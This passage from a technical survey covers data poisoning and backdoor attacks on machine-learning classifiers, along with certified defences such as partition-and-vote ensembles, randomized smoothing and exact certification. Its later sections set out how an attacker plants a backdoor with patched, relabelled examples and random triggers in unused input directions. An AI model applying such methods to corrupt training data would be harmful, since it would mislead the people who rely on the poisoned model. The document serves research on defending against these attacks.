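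Gao and colleagues proved that when the attacker's share of the data does not shrink, the attacker can drive the expected error up to 1 for half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin. The later bound of 42dη implies that such a complete failure requires a fairly large dη. When dη is smaller, a fixed share of altered data still keeps the error from tending to zero, but the learner can remain right on most targets.

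Gao and colleagues also attacked nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network, each trained on the whole dataset. The methods with the best accuracy on clean data, such as convolutional networks, tended to be the most vulnerable. Two common ways to discourage memorisation (randomly dropping parts of the input during training, and penalising large weights) did not help. One possible explanation is that a model flexible enough to fit its data closely is also easy to mislead about a single input.

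### The same argument in ARC's game

In ARC's game, each voting model learns from a sample of inputs labelled by the suspect function. The detector raises an alarm if the models' majority vote on the suspect input disagrees with that function. If the suspect function is the backdoored function g, any sample that includes an input on which g differs from the original function f may mislead the model trained on it.

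Christiano and colleagues therefore keep each sample to about 1/(5ε) inputs, so that it contains such an input with probability at most one fifth. They draw a fresh sample for every vote, so whether one sample contains such an input is independent of the others. With r votes, the chance that a quarter or more of the samples contain a disagreement is at most e^(−r/200), or about 0.005% for 2,000 votes. If fewer than a quarter do, the outcome can be wrong only if at least another quarter of the models err for ordinary reasons, and Markov's inequality bounds that chance as before. Together, these two chances give the bound of about 15dε on the detector's chance of losing.

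A poisoner can choose where to make its alterations. With 100 of them, it will do the most damage by putting one in each of 100 blocks. But it can't spoil more than 100 blocks, so the poisoning proof can bound the number of spoiled votes without using probability. ARC's detector has no such fixed limit, and must instead take enough votes to make it unlikely that too many are spoiled. It can do this because another vote only requires another sample, whereas every additional vote for the poisoning learner makes all the blocks smaller.

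The two bounds have the same form because both methods need samples small enough that most of them contain no corrupted examples. The largest such sample contains roughly 1/budget examples, and a model trained on that many has an error of about d times the budget, whether the budget is η or ε.

### When no function fits the data

The results so far assume that some function in the class fits the clean data perfectly. The agnostic setting drops this assumption and compares the learner's error with OPT, the error of the best function in the class. With a suitable base learner, Stable Partition and Vote has an adversarial risk of at most a constant times OPT, plus a term proportional to dη. This constant is 1 in ordinary agnostic learning, but it is larger here because Markov's inequality multiplies the base learner's whole error, including the part that no function in the class could avoid.

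Hanneke and colleagues proved that a deterministic learner cannot reduce this constant below 2, using a problem with only one input. Its label is a coin toss that comes up 1 with a probability p unknown to the learner. The learner sees n tosses and predicts the next one. The attacker knows how the next toss will turn out and alters a few of the n tosses before the learner sees them. Without an attacker, the best strategy is to predict the more likely side, which is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller.

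Suppose the coin is fair and the learner predicts whichever side came up more often in a million tosses. The number of 1s will typically differ from 500,000 by about 500, and 99.7% of the time by no more than 1,500. An attacker who can change just over 1,500 tosses, or about 0.15% of the data, can therefore nearly always reverse the majority. If the attacker does this whenever the majority matches the next toss, the learner is wrong almost every time, while random guessing would be right half the time.

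Every other deterministic rule has the same weakness. A reasonable rule predicts 0 after seeing only 0s and 1 after seeing only 1s. As p goes from 0 to 1, the probability that the rule predicts 1 changes continuously from 0 to 1, so it equals one half at some value of p. An inequality proved by Michel Talagrand implies that if half of all random sequences lead to a given prediction, nearly every other sequence is only a small multiple of √n changes away from one that does. At that value of p, an attacker who can make that many changes can therefore almost always obtain whichever prediction it wants. For a million tosses, 3,000 changes are enough in more than 99.9% of cases.

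Hanneke and colleagues state the result as an error of at least 2 × OPT, while later work describes it as an error close to 1. The two descriptions are compatible because the attack pushes the error close to 1 and OPT for a coin is at most one half, so the error is about 2 × OPT or more. The positive result for the vote also still holds, because a bound of at least 2 × OPT allows an error of 1 when OPT is one half. The bound is informative only when the best function in the class is fairly accurate.

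### Random choices and the poisoned coin

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, showed that a learner can escape this attack by making random choices. The learner's best achievable excess error, which is its adversarial risk minus OPT, is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

For the coin, the learner can pick about 1/η of the tosses at random and predict the majority among them. With η = 0.0001, it uses 10,000 tosses, and the attacker has altered one of them on average. A single toss decides the majority among 10,000 fair tosses only about 1% of the time, so the attacker gains little. The small sample also causes some mistakes even without an attacker when the coin is slightly biased. Both effects are of order √η, which is 1% here.

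This learner does better by throwing away most of its data. The number of tosses the attacker can alter grows in proportion to n, but the chance variation in the number of 1s grows only with √n. In a billion tosses, the attacker may alter 100,000, while the number of 1s typically differs from half a billion by about 16,000. The attacker could therefore control the output of a learner that counted every toss.

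No learner can do much better than √η on the coin. With η = 0.0001, a learner has to predict mostly 0 when p is 49% and mostly 1 when p is 51%, or its ordinary mistakes on clean data will already add about a percentage point to its error. The probability that it predicts 1 must therefore rise from near 0 to near 1 between those values of p. If we divide that range into 100 steps of 0.02 percentage points, the probability rises by about a percentage point on at least one step. The attacker chooses a coin whose p lies in the middle of that step and alters 0.01% of the data. If the next toss will be 1, it makes the data look as if they came from the lower end of the step, and if the next toss will be 0, from the upper end. This adds about half a percentage point to the learner's error. A learner could limit the error the attacker adds by making the rise more gradual, but it would then make more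 ordinary mistakes at 49% and 51%.

A class of VC dimension d can represent d separate coins. If each coin provides an equal share of the data, the attacker can use its whole budget on the coin it is targeting and alter a fraction dη of that coin's data. The argument for one coin then suggests an excess error of √(dη).

Chornomaz and colleagues had to repair a gap in this reasoning. The attacker must fix the biases of all the coins before a random draw selects the target. If those biases followed a pattern, the learner could work out the target's bias from the other coins, which the attacker has left alone. They therefore draw each bias independently from a probability distribution that is hard for all learners. A larger dataset doesn't remove the problem, because for every learner there is a single fixed distribution on which the attacker can force an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely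 many sample sizes.

For dη = 0.001, as in the running example, √(dη) is about 0.03. Ignoring constants, imperfect labels make the same poisoning budget about 30 times as damaging.

### Choosing a function with exponential weights

Training on a small random sample works for the coin because the attacker has to change many tosses to reverse the majority in most samples. For a general class of functions, changing a single example might make a standard learner choose a very different function. Chornomaz and colleagues instead choose the function itself at random. Suppose the class contains m functions, and let L(h) be the share of training examples that h mislabels. The learner picks h with probability proportional to e^(−λL(h)), where λ is √(ln m / η).

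With 1,000 functions and η = 0.0001, λ is about 263. If one function mislabels one percentage point more of the data than another, the learner is about 14 times less likely to choose it. But altering 0.01% of the data changes L(h) by at most 0.0001, which changes the probability of any function by at most about 5%. The attacker therefore cannot move the learner's prediction far on any target. A larger λ would concentrate the choice on the best functions but make it more sensitive to tampering. At the chosen value, the extra error from choosing less accurate functions and the attacker's influence on the prediction are both of order √(η ln m). The method comes from differential privacy, the study of algorithms whose output barely depends on any one person's data.

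An infinite class needs another step, because ln m would be infinite. If the class has VC dimension d, the learner draws about √(d/(4η)) examples from the first half of the dataset and keeps one function for each way the class can label them. For d = 10 and η = 0.0001, it draws 158 examples, and the chance that they include an altered one is at most about 3%. The learner then applies the exponential weights to the kept functions, using the second half of the data. The logarithm of the number of kept functions is at most d times a logarithmic factor, so √(η ln m) becomes roughly √(dη).

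Christiano and colleagues had noticed that a similar method works in ARC's game. Instead of taking a vote, their detector can pick a random function near the suspect one, with a probability that falls exponentially as the two disagree more. This gives the same guarantee up to logarithmic factors.

Chornomaz and colleagues proved that any randomised learner, including the exponential-weights learner, can be converted into one that doesn't need to keep its random choices secret, even though an attacker who knows those choices faces a deterministic learner. If the original learner labels the target 1 with probability a on a given dataset, the new learner draws one number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and labels the target 1 if r is at most a. An attacker who wants the label 0 does best with the dataset that makes a as small as possible, and one who wants the label 1 does best with the dataset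 that makes a as large as possible. Neither dataset depends on r, so seeing r before poisoning the data gives the attacker no advantage.

For any known r, the new learner is deterministic, so it is still fragile at some bias of the coin. But that bias depends on r, and the attacker had to choose the coin before the learner drew r. The random numbers r can be public as long as the data source does not depend on them.

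### Computation, targets and constants

These theorems put no limit on the learner's computing power. The base algorithm behind the 42dη bound takes exponential time because it searches through the possible orientations of a large graph. Partition and vote adds little to the running time of the learner it uses. For half-spaces, Hanneke and colleagues cite a fast, standard support vector machine method with the same error bound of d/(m + 1). An efficient learner can therefore reach 42dη for that class, although the function produced by the vote will generally not be a half-space. Splitting the data does not help for classes such as polynomial-size circuits, which no efficient algorithm can learn under standard cryptographic assumptions. The exponential-weights learner needs a lot of computation even for small classes. With d = 10 and η = 0.0001, it may have to compare about 2 × 10^15 functions.

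The guarantees are also averages over targets drawn from the same distribution as the clean data, so they don't cover an attacker who can choose an unusual target or add a yellow square to an ordinary one. They hold for the worst possible distribution, and particular distributions can allow much more poisoning. Gao and colleagues studied half-spaces through the origin when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. In that case, a proper learner can succeed as long as the altered share is small compared with 1/√d, while the general bound requires it to be small compared with 1/d. In 10,000 dimensions, 1/√d is 1% and 1/d is 0.01%.

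The constants make the bounds hard to use directly. Chornomaz and colleagues' explicit upper bound is 36√(dη) × ln(e/dη), which exceeds 100% unless dη is below about four in a million. In the realizable setting, for a neural network with a VC dimension of a billion, 42dη is below 100% only if η is below one in 42 billion.

One step in the proof by Hanneke and colleagues avoids this problem because it does not involve d. It shows that, for any class and learning algorithm, the adversarial risk of the vote is at most six times the error of a single model trained on one clean block. If a network trained on 1/(7η) examples mislabels 2% of fresh inputs, the vote has an adversarial risk of at most 12%, however large the network's VC dimension is. How well partition and vote works in practice therefore depends on how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained on only a small part of the data.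 The margin of the vote on an input also gives a certificate, which is a number of alterations to the training set below which the prediction provably cannot change.

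## Certified defences on image datasets

For a large neural network, the bound of 42dη is useless unless η is tiny. But we can count an ensemble's votes on a given input. If the winning label is far ahead, an attacker would have to alter many training examples to overturn it, whatever the VC dimension of the class. Two years before the theorem, Levine and Feizi (2020) used this idea in *Deep Partition Aggregation* to build what they describe as the first certified defence against attackers who can add and remove arbitrary training examples.

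### Hashing, training and voting

Deep Partition Aggregation works with any number of classes and has three steps.

1. Assign each training example to one of k blocks. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide the sum by k and use the remainder as the block number.
2. Train one neural network on each block.
3. Give a new image the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, the one that comes first in a fixed list wins.

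The block number depends only on the example itself, as in the later scheme of Gao and colleagues. Levine and Feizi also sort each block and fix the random seed before training, so the same block always produces the same network. One insertion or deletion can therefore change only one vote. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may land in a different block.

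Suppose 50 networks vote on a photograph. Cat gets 26 votes, dog gets 11, and the other 13 are spread evenly over the remaining classes. The most efficient attack switches votes from cat to dog, and each switch reduces cat's lead of 15 by two. Cat still wins 19 to 18 after seven switches, but dog could win 19 to 18 after eight. The certificate is therefore 7, which covers seven added pictures or three altered ones. In general, the certificate is half the lead, rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, the lead is reduced by one before halving.

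In practice, the defender has only a dataset that the attacker may already have altered. The certificate is still useful because its guarantee holds in both directions. If the clean dataset is within seven insertions and deletions of the one the defender used, an ensemble trained on the clean dataset would also have answered "cat", though the certificate does not show that this answer is correct.

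### What the certificates cost in accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested the method on three standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). Their main measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the ensemble labels correctly and certifies against an attack of a given size. The last column of the table gives the attack size at which certified accuracy is 50%.

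| Dataset | Training pictures | Blocks | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions tolerated for half the test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
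| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

MNIST digits are easy enough to classify that 3,000 networks, each trained on about 20 pictures and right only half the time, reach 93% accuracy by voting. Half the test digits are then certified against insertions of up to 0.85% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figure is 0.018%, and the defence loses much more accuracy. A vote of 50 networks is right on only 70% of clean pictures, while ordinary networks trained on the whole dataset had passed 90% by the mid-2010s.

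More blocks allow larger certificates, since k networks can never certify more than k/2 changes, but they also make each network less accurate. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment and reports results at several attack sizes. Against 10 insertions or deletions, 46% of test images are certified with 50 blocks and 44% with 250. Against 20, the figures are 19% and 34%. A defender who expects a larger attack should use more blocks, although the ensemble will then be wrong more often when there is no attack.

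Most of the loss in accuracy comes from learning image features from so few pictures. Levine and Feizi showed this with a variant for attackers who can change labels but not pictures. Every network uses features learned from the entire dataset without its labels, and only the labels are split into blocks. With 50 blocks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 70% to 91%. With 1,000 blocks it is still 89%, and half the test pictures are certified against 392 changed labels. On the simpler task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, a specialised version classified 95.5% of test pictures correctly and certified all of those against 5,952 changed labels out of 13,007. These guarantees don't hold if the attacker can also add or alter pictures, because that could poison the shared features.

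### Bagging, overlapping blocks and run-offs

Jia, Cao and Gong certified bagging, a different kind of ensemble, at about the same time. Each network trains on a random sample from the whole dataset, so one altered example can end up in many samples. The certificate relies on most samples containing no altered examples. If each network trains on 1,000 draws from 50,000 pictures and the attacker has altered 10, about 18% of samples contain at least one altered picture. Even if all the networks trained on those samples switch to the attacker's label, the ensemble's prediction stays the same if it led by more than 37 percentage points of the vote.

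Nobody can train a network on every possible sample, so the defender estimates the vote from a limited number of them, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Wang and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, bagging and a closely related method certify less than 40% of test images against 10 poisoned examples and less than 25% against 20, with an error rate of 0.1%. Deep Partition Aggregation certifies 46% against 10 and 34% against 20 with no chance of error, though each figure requires a different number of blocks. The comparison is slightly unfair to bagging because Jia and colleagues analysed it under a somewhat more general attack.

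Wang and colleagues proposed Finite Aggregation, which lets blocks overlap in a fixed pattern. For example, the defender cuts the data into 800 pieces and trains 800 networks on 16 pieces each. Each network still trains on a fiftieth of the data, and each piece goes to 16 networks. An inserted picture lands in one piece, so it can influence 16 of the 800 votes, the same 2% as one vote in 50.

The gain comes from counting how those 16 networks vote. In the original method, the attacker can pick a block whose network votes for cat and switch it to dog, which reduces cat's lead by the equivalent of 32 votes out of 800. But 16 networks rarely all agree. If 10 of them vote for cat, three for dog and three for something else, switching all of them to dog reduces the lead by only 20 + 0 + 3 = 23 votes. The certificate assumes that the attacker chooses the most damaging pieces, but even those usually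 reduce the lead by less than 32.

This method raised the share of CIFAR-10 pictures certified against 10 changes from 46.4% to 50.3%, using 1,600 networks instead of 50. The largest gains were 3.1 percentage points on MNIST and 4.8 on GTSRB. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed, but the defender had to train up to 32 times as many networks.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) keeps the same networks but counts their votes differently. In a plain vote, networks that choose neither of the two leading classes don't affect the lead. *Run-Off Election* adds a second round in which every network votes for whichever of the two leaders it scores higher. Suppose cat has 20 votes, dog has 14 and each of the other eight classes has two. Cat's lead of six gives a certificate of 3. If 11 of the 16 networks that chose another class score cat above dog, cat wins the run-off by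 31 to 19, and the lead of 12 allows a certificate of 6.

However, the attacker can now also try to push cat out of the top two in the first round, or replace dog with a third class that has a better chance against cat. For each kind of attack, the defender calculates a number of changes that is certain to be too few, and the certificate is the smallest of these numbers. In the example, pushing cat out in the first round would take at least nine changes, because a class with two votes would have to catch up with cat's 20. The certificate therefore remains 6, provided that cat would also beat each of those eight classes in a run-off by more than it beats dog.

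Adding a run-off to Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on GTSRB. In some cases, a run-off among networks trained on separate blocks of data did better than Finite Aggregation with about one thirty-second of the training computation. Rezaei and colleagues also report improvements of 12 to 27 points over the previous best results, using a version that uses extra computation to make each network more accurate. The run-off accounts for less than four points of this, so most of the improvement came from the more accurate networks.

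### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) suggests why the quality of the individual networks matters so much. Suppose the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to label a given input correctly with some fixed probability. The conjecture is that, with a training set of N examples, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n insertions and deletions, and that an attacker who can make that many changes can reduce accuracy on that input to the level of random guessing.

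The simplest case that Wang and colleagues prove is a task in which the learner can only memorise. If there are 1,000 equally common inputs whose labels reveal nothing about one another, a learner needs on the order of 1,000 examples before it is likely to have seen a particular input, so n is about 1,000. In a training set of N = 50,000, that input appears about N/n = 50 times, and an attacker who deletes every copy leaves no evidence about its label.

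The proof has to exclude learners that predict "cat" regardless of the data, since poisoning cannot change their predictions. Wang and colleagues therefore consider only learners that treat the labels symmetrically, meaning that swapping two labels throughout the relevant training data also swaps them in the learner's predictions.

They prove a similar result for the opposite extreme, in which the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to learn each group's label. With k groups, n is proportional to k, and the attacker must alter a share of the data proportional to 1/k. This helps explain why the certificates for the digits 1 and 7 were so large. If good features separate the two digits almost perfectly, a few labeled examples are enough to identify both groups, and N/n is a large part of the dataset.

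The theorem of Hanneke and colleagues similarly relates the share of poison a learner can tolerate to the number of clean examples it needs. But their result is about the worst distribution for a class of functions. The conjecture is about one input in one task, so it allows a handwritten 1 to be harder to poison than an 8, which is easier to confuse with other digits.

The conjecture fails when labels are very noisy. For example, a learner might have to name the more likely label of a single input whose label is 1 with probability 51%. Being right 90% of the time takes about 4,100 clean examples, so with a million examples N/n is about 244. But the full million contains about 20,000 more ones than zeros, so an attacker needs thousands of changes to overturn a majority vote. As the probability approaches 50%, this surplus shrinks in proportion to the distance from 50%, while N/n shrinks with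 the square of that distance. Wang and colleagues also analyse noisy data in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points, but they show only a lower bound on the number of examples the learner needs. The learner may need many more, in which case N/n could be much smaller than the number of changes a defence can tolerate.

For data with reliable labels, the conjecture implies that partitioning is about as good as any defence can be. If n examples are enough to train an accurate network, N examples are enough for N/n such networks, and an attacker must spoil a fixed share of them. Improving the defence then means finding a learner that needs fewer examples.

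Wang and colleagues tested this by training the networks for longer on automatically transformed copies of the images, a common technique called data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the networks reached the same accuracy with half as much data. The defender could therefore use twice as many blocks, which roughly doubled the certified attack size. On GTSRB, a quarter to a third of the data was enough, and the certified attack size more than tripled. Certified accuracy stayed about the same on both datasets.

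Wang and colleagues also examined a rival defence based on nearest neighbours, which had tolerated far more poisoning than Deep Partition Aggregation when the defender was willing to accept low accuracy. If the conjecture is right, the rival must contain a learner that needs less data. They extracted such a learner, which compares pictures by the directions of their edges, and used it to replace the neural networks in Deep Partition Aggregation. Deep Partition Aggregation then did about as well as the rival.

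The conjecture and the certified accuracies above all assume that the attacker can poison the training set differently for each test image. An attacker who must use one poisoned dataset against the whole test set is weaker. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture may overestimate such an attacker, because different test inputs may require different poisons. For example, when Finite Aggregation uses 50 disjoint blocks on CIFAR-10, 67.9% of test images are individually safe against a single insertion or deletion, but no single change can reduce accuracy on the whole test set below 68.8%.

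### Why a trigger needs a second guarantee

All of these certificates cover changes to the training set, but a backdoor attacker also changes the test input, for example by putting a yellow square on a road sign. The defender can still count the ensemble's votes on the altered photograph. If the certificate is large enough to cover the attacker's changes to the training set, the ensemble gives the same answer for that photograph as an ensemble trained on clean data would have given.

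This protects the user only if the clean ensemble would have ignored the square. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states this condition, counting backdoors among the attacks that aggregation stops as long as the trigger does not already work on a model trained without poison. It is plausible that a small sticker meets this condition. But researchers have known since 2013 that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture can fool a network trained on clean data, in which case a poisoning certificate would confirm the wrong answer.

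Certified accuracy on clean test images is also weak evidence about images with a trigger, because the trigger may split the vote, which could make the certificate for that image small or zero.

### Smoothing over the training data and the input together

Randomized smoothing, first developed against attacks on test inputs, covers both changes at once. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and takes a vote. If the attacker's change is small compared with the noise, noisy copies of the original and altered inputs are hard to tell apart, so the vote must be nearly the same.

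RAB, a defence by Weber and colleagues, treats the whole training set and the test input as one long input. The defender adds Gaussian noise to every training picture, trains a model, adds noise to the test picture and records the model's answer, then repeats this with fresh noise. An attacker who alters m pictures by a distance of 1 each, where distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, moves the training set as a whole by √m. The defender therefore has to add more noise as m grows, until the models can no longer recognise anything.

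Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine noise with bagging, so that each model sees only a few of the altered pictures. If the attacker alters 2% of 13,000 training pictures and the test picture, each by a distance of at most 1, the total distance without bagging is at most the square root of 261, or about 16. If each model trains on 100 random pictures, about two of them are altered, and the total distance is typically at most the square root of 3, or about 1.7.

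If the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 2, the formulas of Rose and Oprea give a limit of about 32 percentage points on how far the attacker can move any label's share of the vote, averaged over the number of altered pictures a sample might contain. A label with at least 83% of the vote is therefore safe, even though the attacker has changed the picture itself. Without bagging, the same noise gives no guarantee, because the attacker could in principle move almost the entire vote.

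This calculation uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is one of the f-divergences, which average a convex function of the ratio between two probability distributions, and Rose and Oprea allow any of them. Their method first bounds how far an attacker can move the distribution of noisy datasets, which requires only a short sum over the number of altered pictures in a sample. It then checks whether any vote within that bound would give a different winner. This check uses only the vote shares of the leading label, the runner-up and all other labels combined.

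The defender can set separate limits on how many training examples the attacker alters and on how much the attacker changes each image, its label, and the test input. The attacker may replace examples but not add or delete them. Earlier certificates for bagging and for one kind of discrete noise are special cases of this one.

In a test with images of the digits 1 and 7, the attacker could alter training and test images by a distance of at most 1 but could not change the labels. RAB certified essentially nothing once the attacker controlled more than 0.5% of the training set, while the new method still had a certified accuracy of over 45% when the attacker controlled 2%. This is a large improvement over RAB but still a weak guarantee, because a classifier that always answers 1 is right on about half of such a test set and no attack can change its answers.

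The limit on distance also matters. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the single bright pixel that Gu and colleagues used as a trigger for digits changes a picture by a distance of at most 1. A coloured patch of 10 by 10 pixels, in which every colour value changes by half the scale, changes it by almost 9. When only the training pictures were changed, Rose and Oprea found that by a distance of 2 on MNIST, bagging with noise certified little more than bagging without it. Noise on the labels helped only in tasks with two classes. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the experiments used 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

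### Certifying ordinary training

Voting and smoothing certify an ensemble that the defender built for the purpose. They provide no guarantee for a single network trained on all the data, which is what most people use. To certify that network, the defender has to work out how every permitted change to the data could affect its weights.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) tracks a range of possible values for each weight through the whole training run. Suppose a training step averages the gradients of 100 examples, each between −1 and 1, and the attacker controls one of them. The attacker can shift the average by at most 0.02, which moves the weight by at most 0.002 if the step size is 0.1. At the next step, the range grows because the attacker can shift the average again and because the gradients of the clean examples now depend on an uncertain weight. After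 the last step, the defender checks whether every combination of weights within the ranges gives the same prediction.

The certificate is sound, meaning that the method never certifies an unsafe prediction. But it is incomplete: the method may fail to certify a safe prediction, because the ranges include combinations of weights that no real attack could produce. The method's advantage is its generality, since the same ranges can also bound the effect of deleting someone's data from the training set, or how much a prediction reveals about any one person.

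In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) replaced loose bounds with exact ones for very small models. They write the attacker's choices, every step of training and the final test as a single system of equations and inequalities, in which some variables are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the attacker alters a given example. A general-purpose solver then searches for the worst attack. Each attack it finds gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and the solver also maintains a proven upper bound. The worst-case damage is known exactly when the two bounds are equal.

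All the models in these experiments had a single linear layer.

| Dataset | Training examples | Input features | Attack studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (two species of flower) | 80 | 4 | Replace 8 examples with arbitrary ones |
| Diabetes (predicting disease progression) | 320 | 10 | Shift 50 target values by up to 0.5 each |
| Halfmoons (two interlocking curves) | 100 | 9, computed from 2 | Flip up to 5 labels with a proven optimum |

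On Halfmoons, the solver could not prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack when the attacker could flip six or more labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. The limit it had proven when time ran out still served as a certificate. The earlier range-based methods certified 0% accuracy on the same small problems, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the size of the datasets. With only 80 or 100 examples, each altered one has a large influence on every step.

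The exact method can also cover backdoors if the test input becomes another variable the attacker controls. The researchers describe how to do this, but they test only attacks on accuracy and on training itself. The guarantee holds only for one random seed and one order of the training examples, so a defender who retrains with a different seed has to compute it again.

The 2025 work on ranges suggests combining the two approaches. Deep Partition Aggregation counts a vote as lost if its block contains even one altered example. If a bound on training showed that one example could not change the answer of the network trained on that block, the vote would still count, and the ensemble's certificate would grow.

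## When a class of models has room for a backdoor

Two road-sign classifiers can agree on every ordinary photograph but disagree on photographs with a yellow square. If a class of models contains such a pair, clean data can't help the learner choose between them, but poisoned examples can. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) measures how much room a class has for this kind of disagreement and proves that an attacker needs it.

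### An attacker who adds patched examples

Manoj and Blum study problems with two labels in the realizable setting, where the class contains a true classifier h* that labels all clean data correctly. They also assume that each label covers at least 2% of inputs. The attack has three steps.

1. The attacker picks a target label and a patch, which is a function that alters an input without changing its true label. With a spam filter, the patch might add an invisible character to an email, and the target label would be "not spam".
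2. The attacker draws m random examples with the other label, applies the patch to each and gives them the target label.
3. The attacker adds these m examples to the clean training set.

The learner then searches the class and returns a function that makes the fewest mistakes on the combined set. The attack succeeds if some function in the class fits the combined set perfectly and if, with high probability, the learner's function gives the target label to nearly all new patched inputs. This must hold however many clean examples the learner collects. With enough clean examples, the learner's function will also be accurate on ordinary email.

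This attacker knows the clean distribution and the true classifier, but it cannot see or remove any clean training examples. Unlike the instance-targeted attacker of Hanneke and colleagues, it can change the test input. It also faces a fixed learning rule, whereas in their theorem the defender can choose the best one.

### Memorization capacity

Memorization capacity is the number of extra sets of inputs that a class can label at will without changing its behaviour on clean data. To define it formally, take a class H, the true classifier h* and a family C of sets of inputs. The class can memorize k sets if C contains k non-empty sets X₁, …, X_k, no two of which overlap, such that for every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k some function h in H meets two conditions:

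- h(x) = b_i for every x in X_i, for each i from 1 to k;
- h(x) = h*(x) with probability 1 when x comes from the clean distribution.

The memorization capacity is the largest such k. Each set must have probability zero under the clean distribution, because h may disagree with h* on any of these sets and still match it on clean data.

Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label changes once, at 0.5. If the class allows up to five changes of label, four are left over. Giving one isolated point the wrong label uses two of them, so the class can memorize at least two points.

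The capacity never exceeds the VC dimension d, because the class shatters any set made by taking one point from each memorized set. It can be much smaller, because a function that labels the memorized sets must also agree with h* everywhere else.

For a backdoor, the family C contains one set for each allowed patch. Each set consists of the patched versions of all inputs that do not have the target label. Manoj and Blum prove two theorems about the capacity over this family.

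If the capacity is at least 1, an attack exists. The attacker needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/β poisoned examples, where β is the share of patched inputs on which the backdoor may fail and δ is the chance that the whole attack fails. The proof uses ordinary PAC learning. Because the poisoned examples are a random sample of patched inputs, a function that fits all of them will also give the target label to nearly all fresh ones. If the capacity is k, the attacker can plant k backdoors with different patches at the same time.

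This formula does not depend on the number of clean examples. For d = 1,000 and β = 1%, the attacker needs about 100,000 examples, ignoring constants. That is about 9% of the training set if there are a million clean examples, but 0.01% if there are a billion.

If the capacity is zero, no attack can meet the conditions. The proof of this theorem assumes that the attacker must be able to make both the error on clean inputs and the failure rate on patched inputs arbitrarily small, so an attacker who accepts a tiny loss of clean accuracy may still succeed against a learner with limited data.

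### Unused directions, and a class with no room

Suppose each input has three coordinates. The first, x₁, lies between −10 and 10, and the third, x₃, is always 0 in clean data. The true classifier returns 1 when x₁ is positive. The attacker's patch sets x₃ to 1, and the target label is 0. The class of linear classifiers also contains the function that returns 1 when x₁ − 20x₃ is positive. On clean inputs x₃ is 0, so the two functions agree. On patched inputs the second function always returns 0, because x₁ − 20 is negative.

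If clean data occupy only s of the d dimensions of the input space, linear classifiers have a memorization capacity of at least d − s, because each unused direction can carry its own backdoor. Gu and colleagues used a bright corner pixel as a backdoor on handwritten digits, which works in much the same way because the strokes of a digit rarely reach the corner.

The attacker can choose a trigger at random, without knowing which directions are free. When d is much larger than s, a random direction lies almost entirely outside the part of the space that clean data occupy. With s = 10 and d = 10,000, a random trigger of length 1 has a component of length about √(10/10,000), or 0.03, within that part. If every clean input is at least 0.1 from the true boundary (a margin of 0.1), a component this small cannot change any true label. Manoj and Blum prove that a random trigger works with high probability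 once d is large compared with s log s divided by the square of the margin.

A learner with prior knowledge can rule out some backdoored functions. In the example with three coordinates, the backdoored function needed a weight of −20 on x₃. Suppose the learner knows the margin γ, limits the total size of the weights to 1/γ, and requires a score of at least 1 for one label and at most −1 for the other. A patch no longer than γ would have to move the score by at least 2, which takes weights of total size at least 2/γ. With enough poisoned examples, no permitted function fits the training set perfectly, so the learner can tell that something is wrong.

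A class with no room for a backdoor is the set of classifiers that divide a disc with a straight line through its centre, when the data are spread evenly over the disc. Any two different lines disagree on a pair of wedges, and both wedges contain clean data, so every alternative to the true line mislabels some clean inputs. Manoj and Blum prove that the capacity is zero for the analogous problem in any number of dimensions, excluding points exactly on the true boundary.

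The same disc illustrates the weakness of the second theorem. Tilting the line by a hundredth of a degree mislabels one point in 18,000. With 1,000 clean examples, there is about a 95% chance that none falls in the two mislabelled wedges. In that case, an attacker whose patch can move inputs into the wedge they need could plant a backdoor that no clean example contradicts.

### Triggers outside the clean distribution

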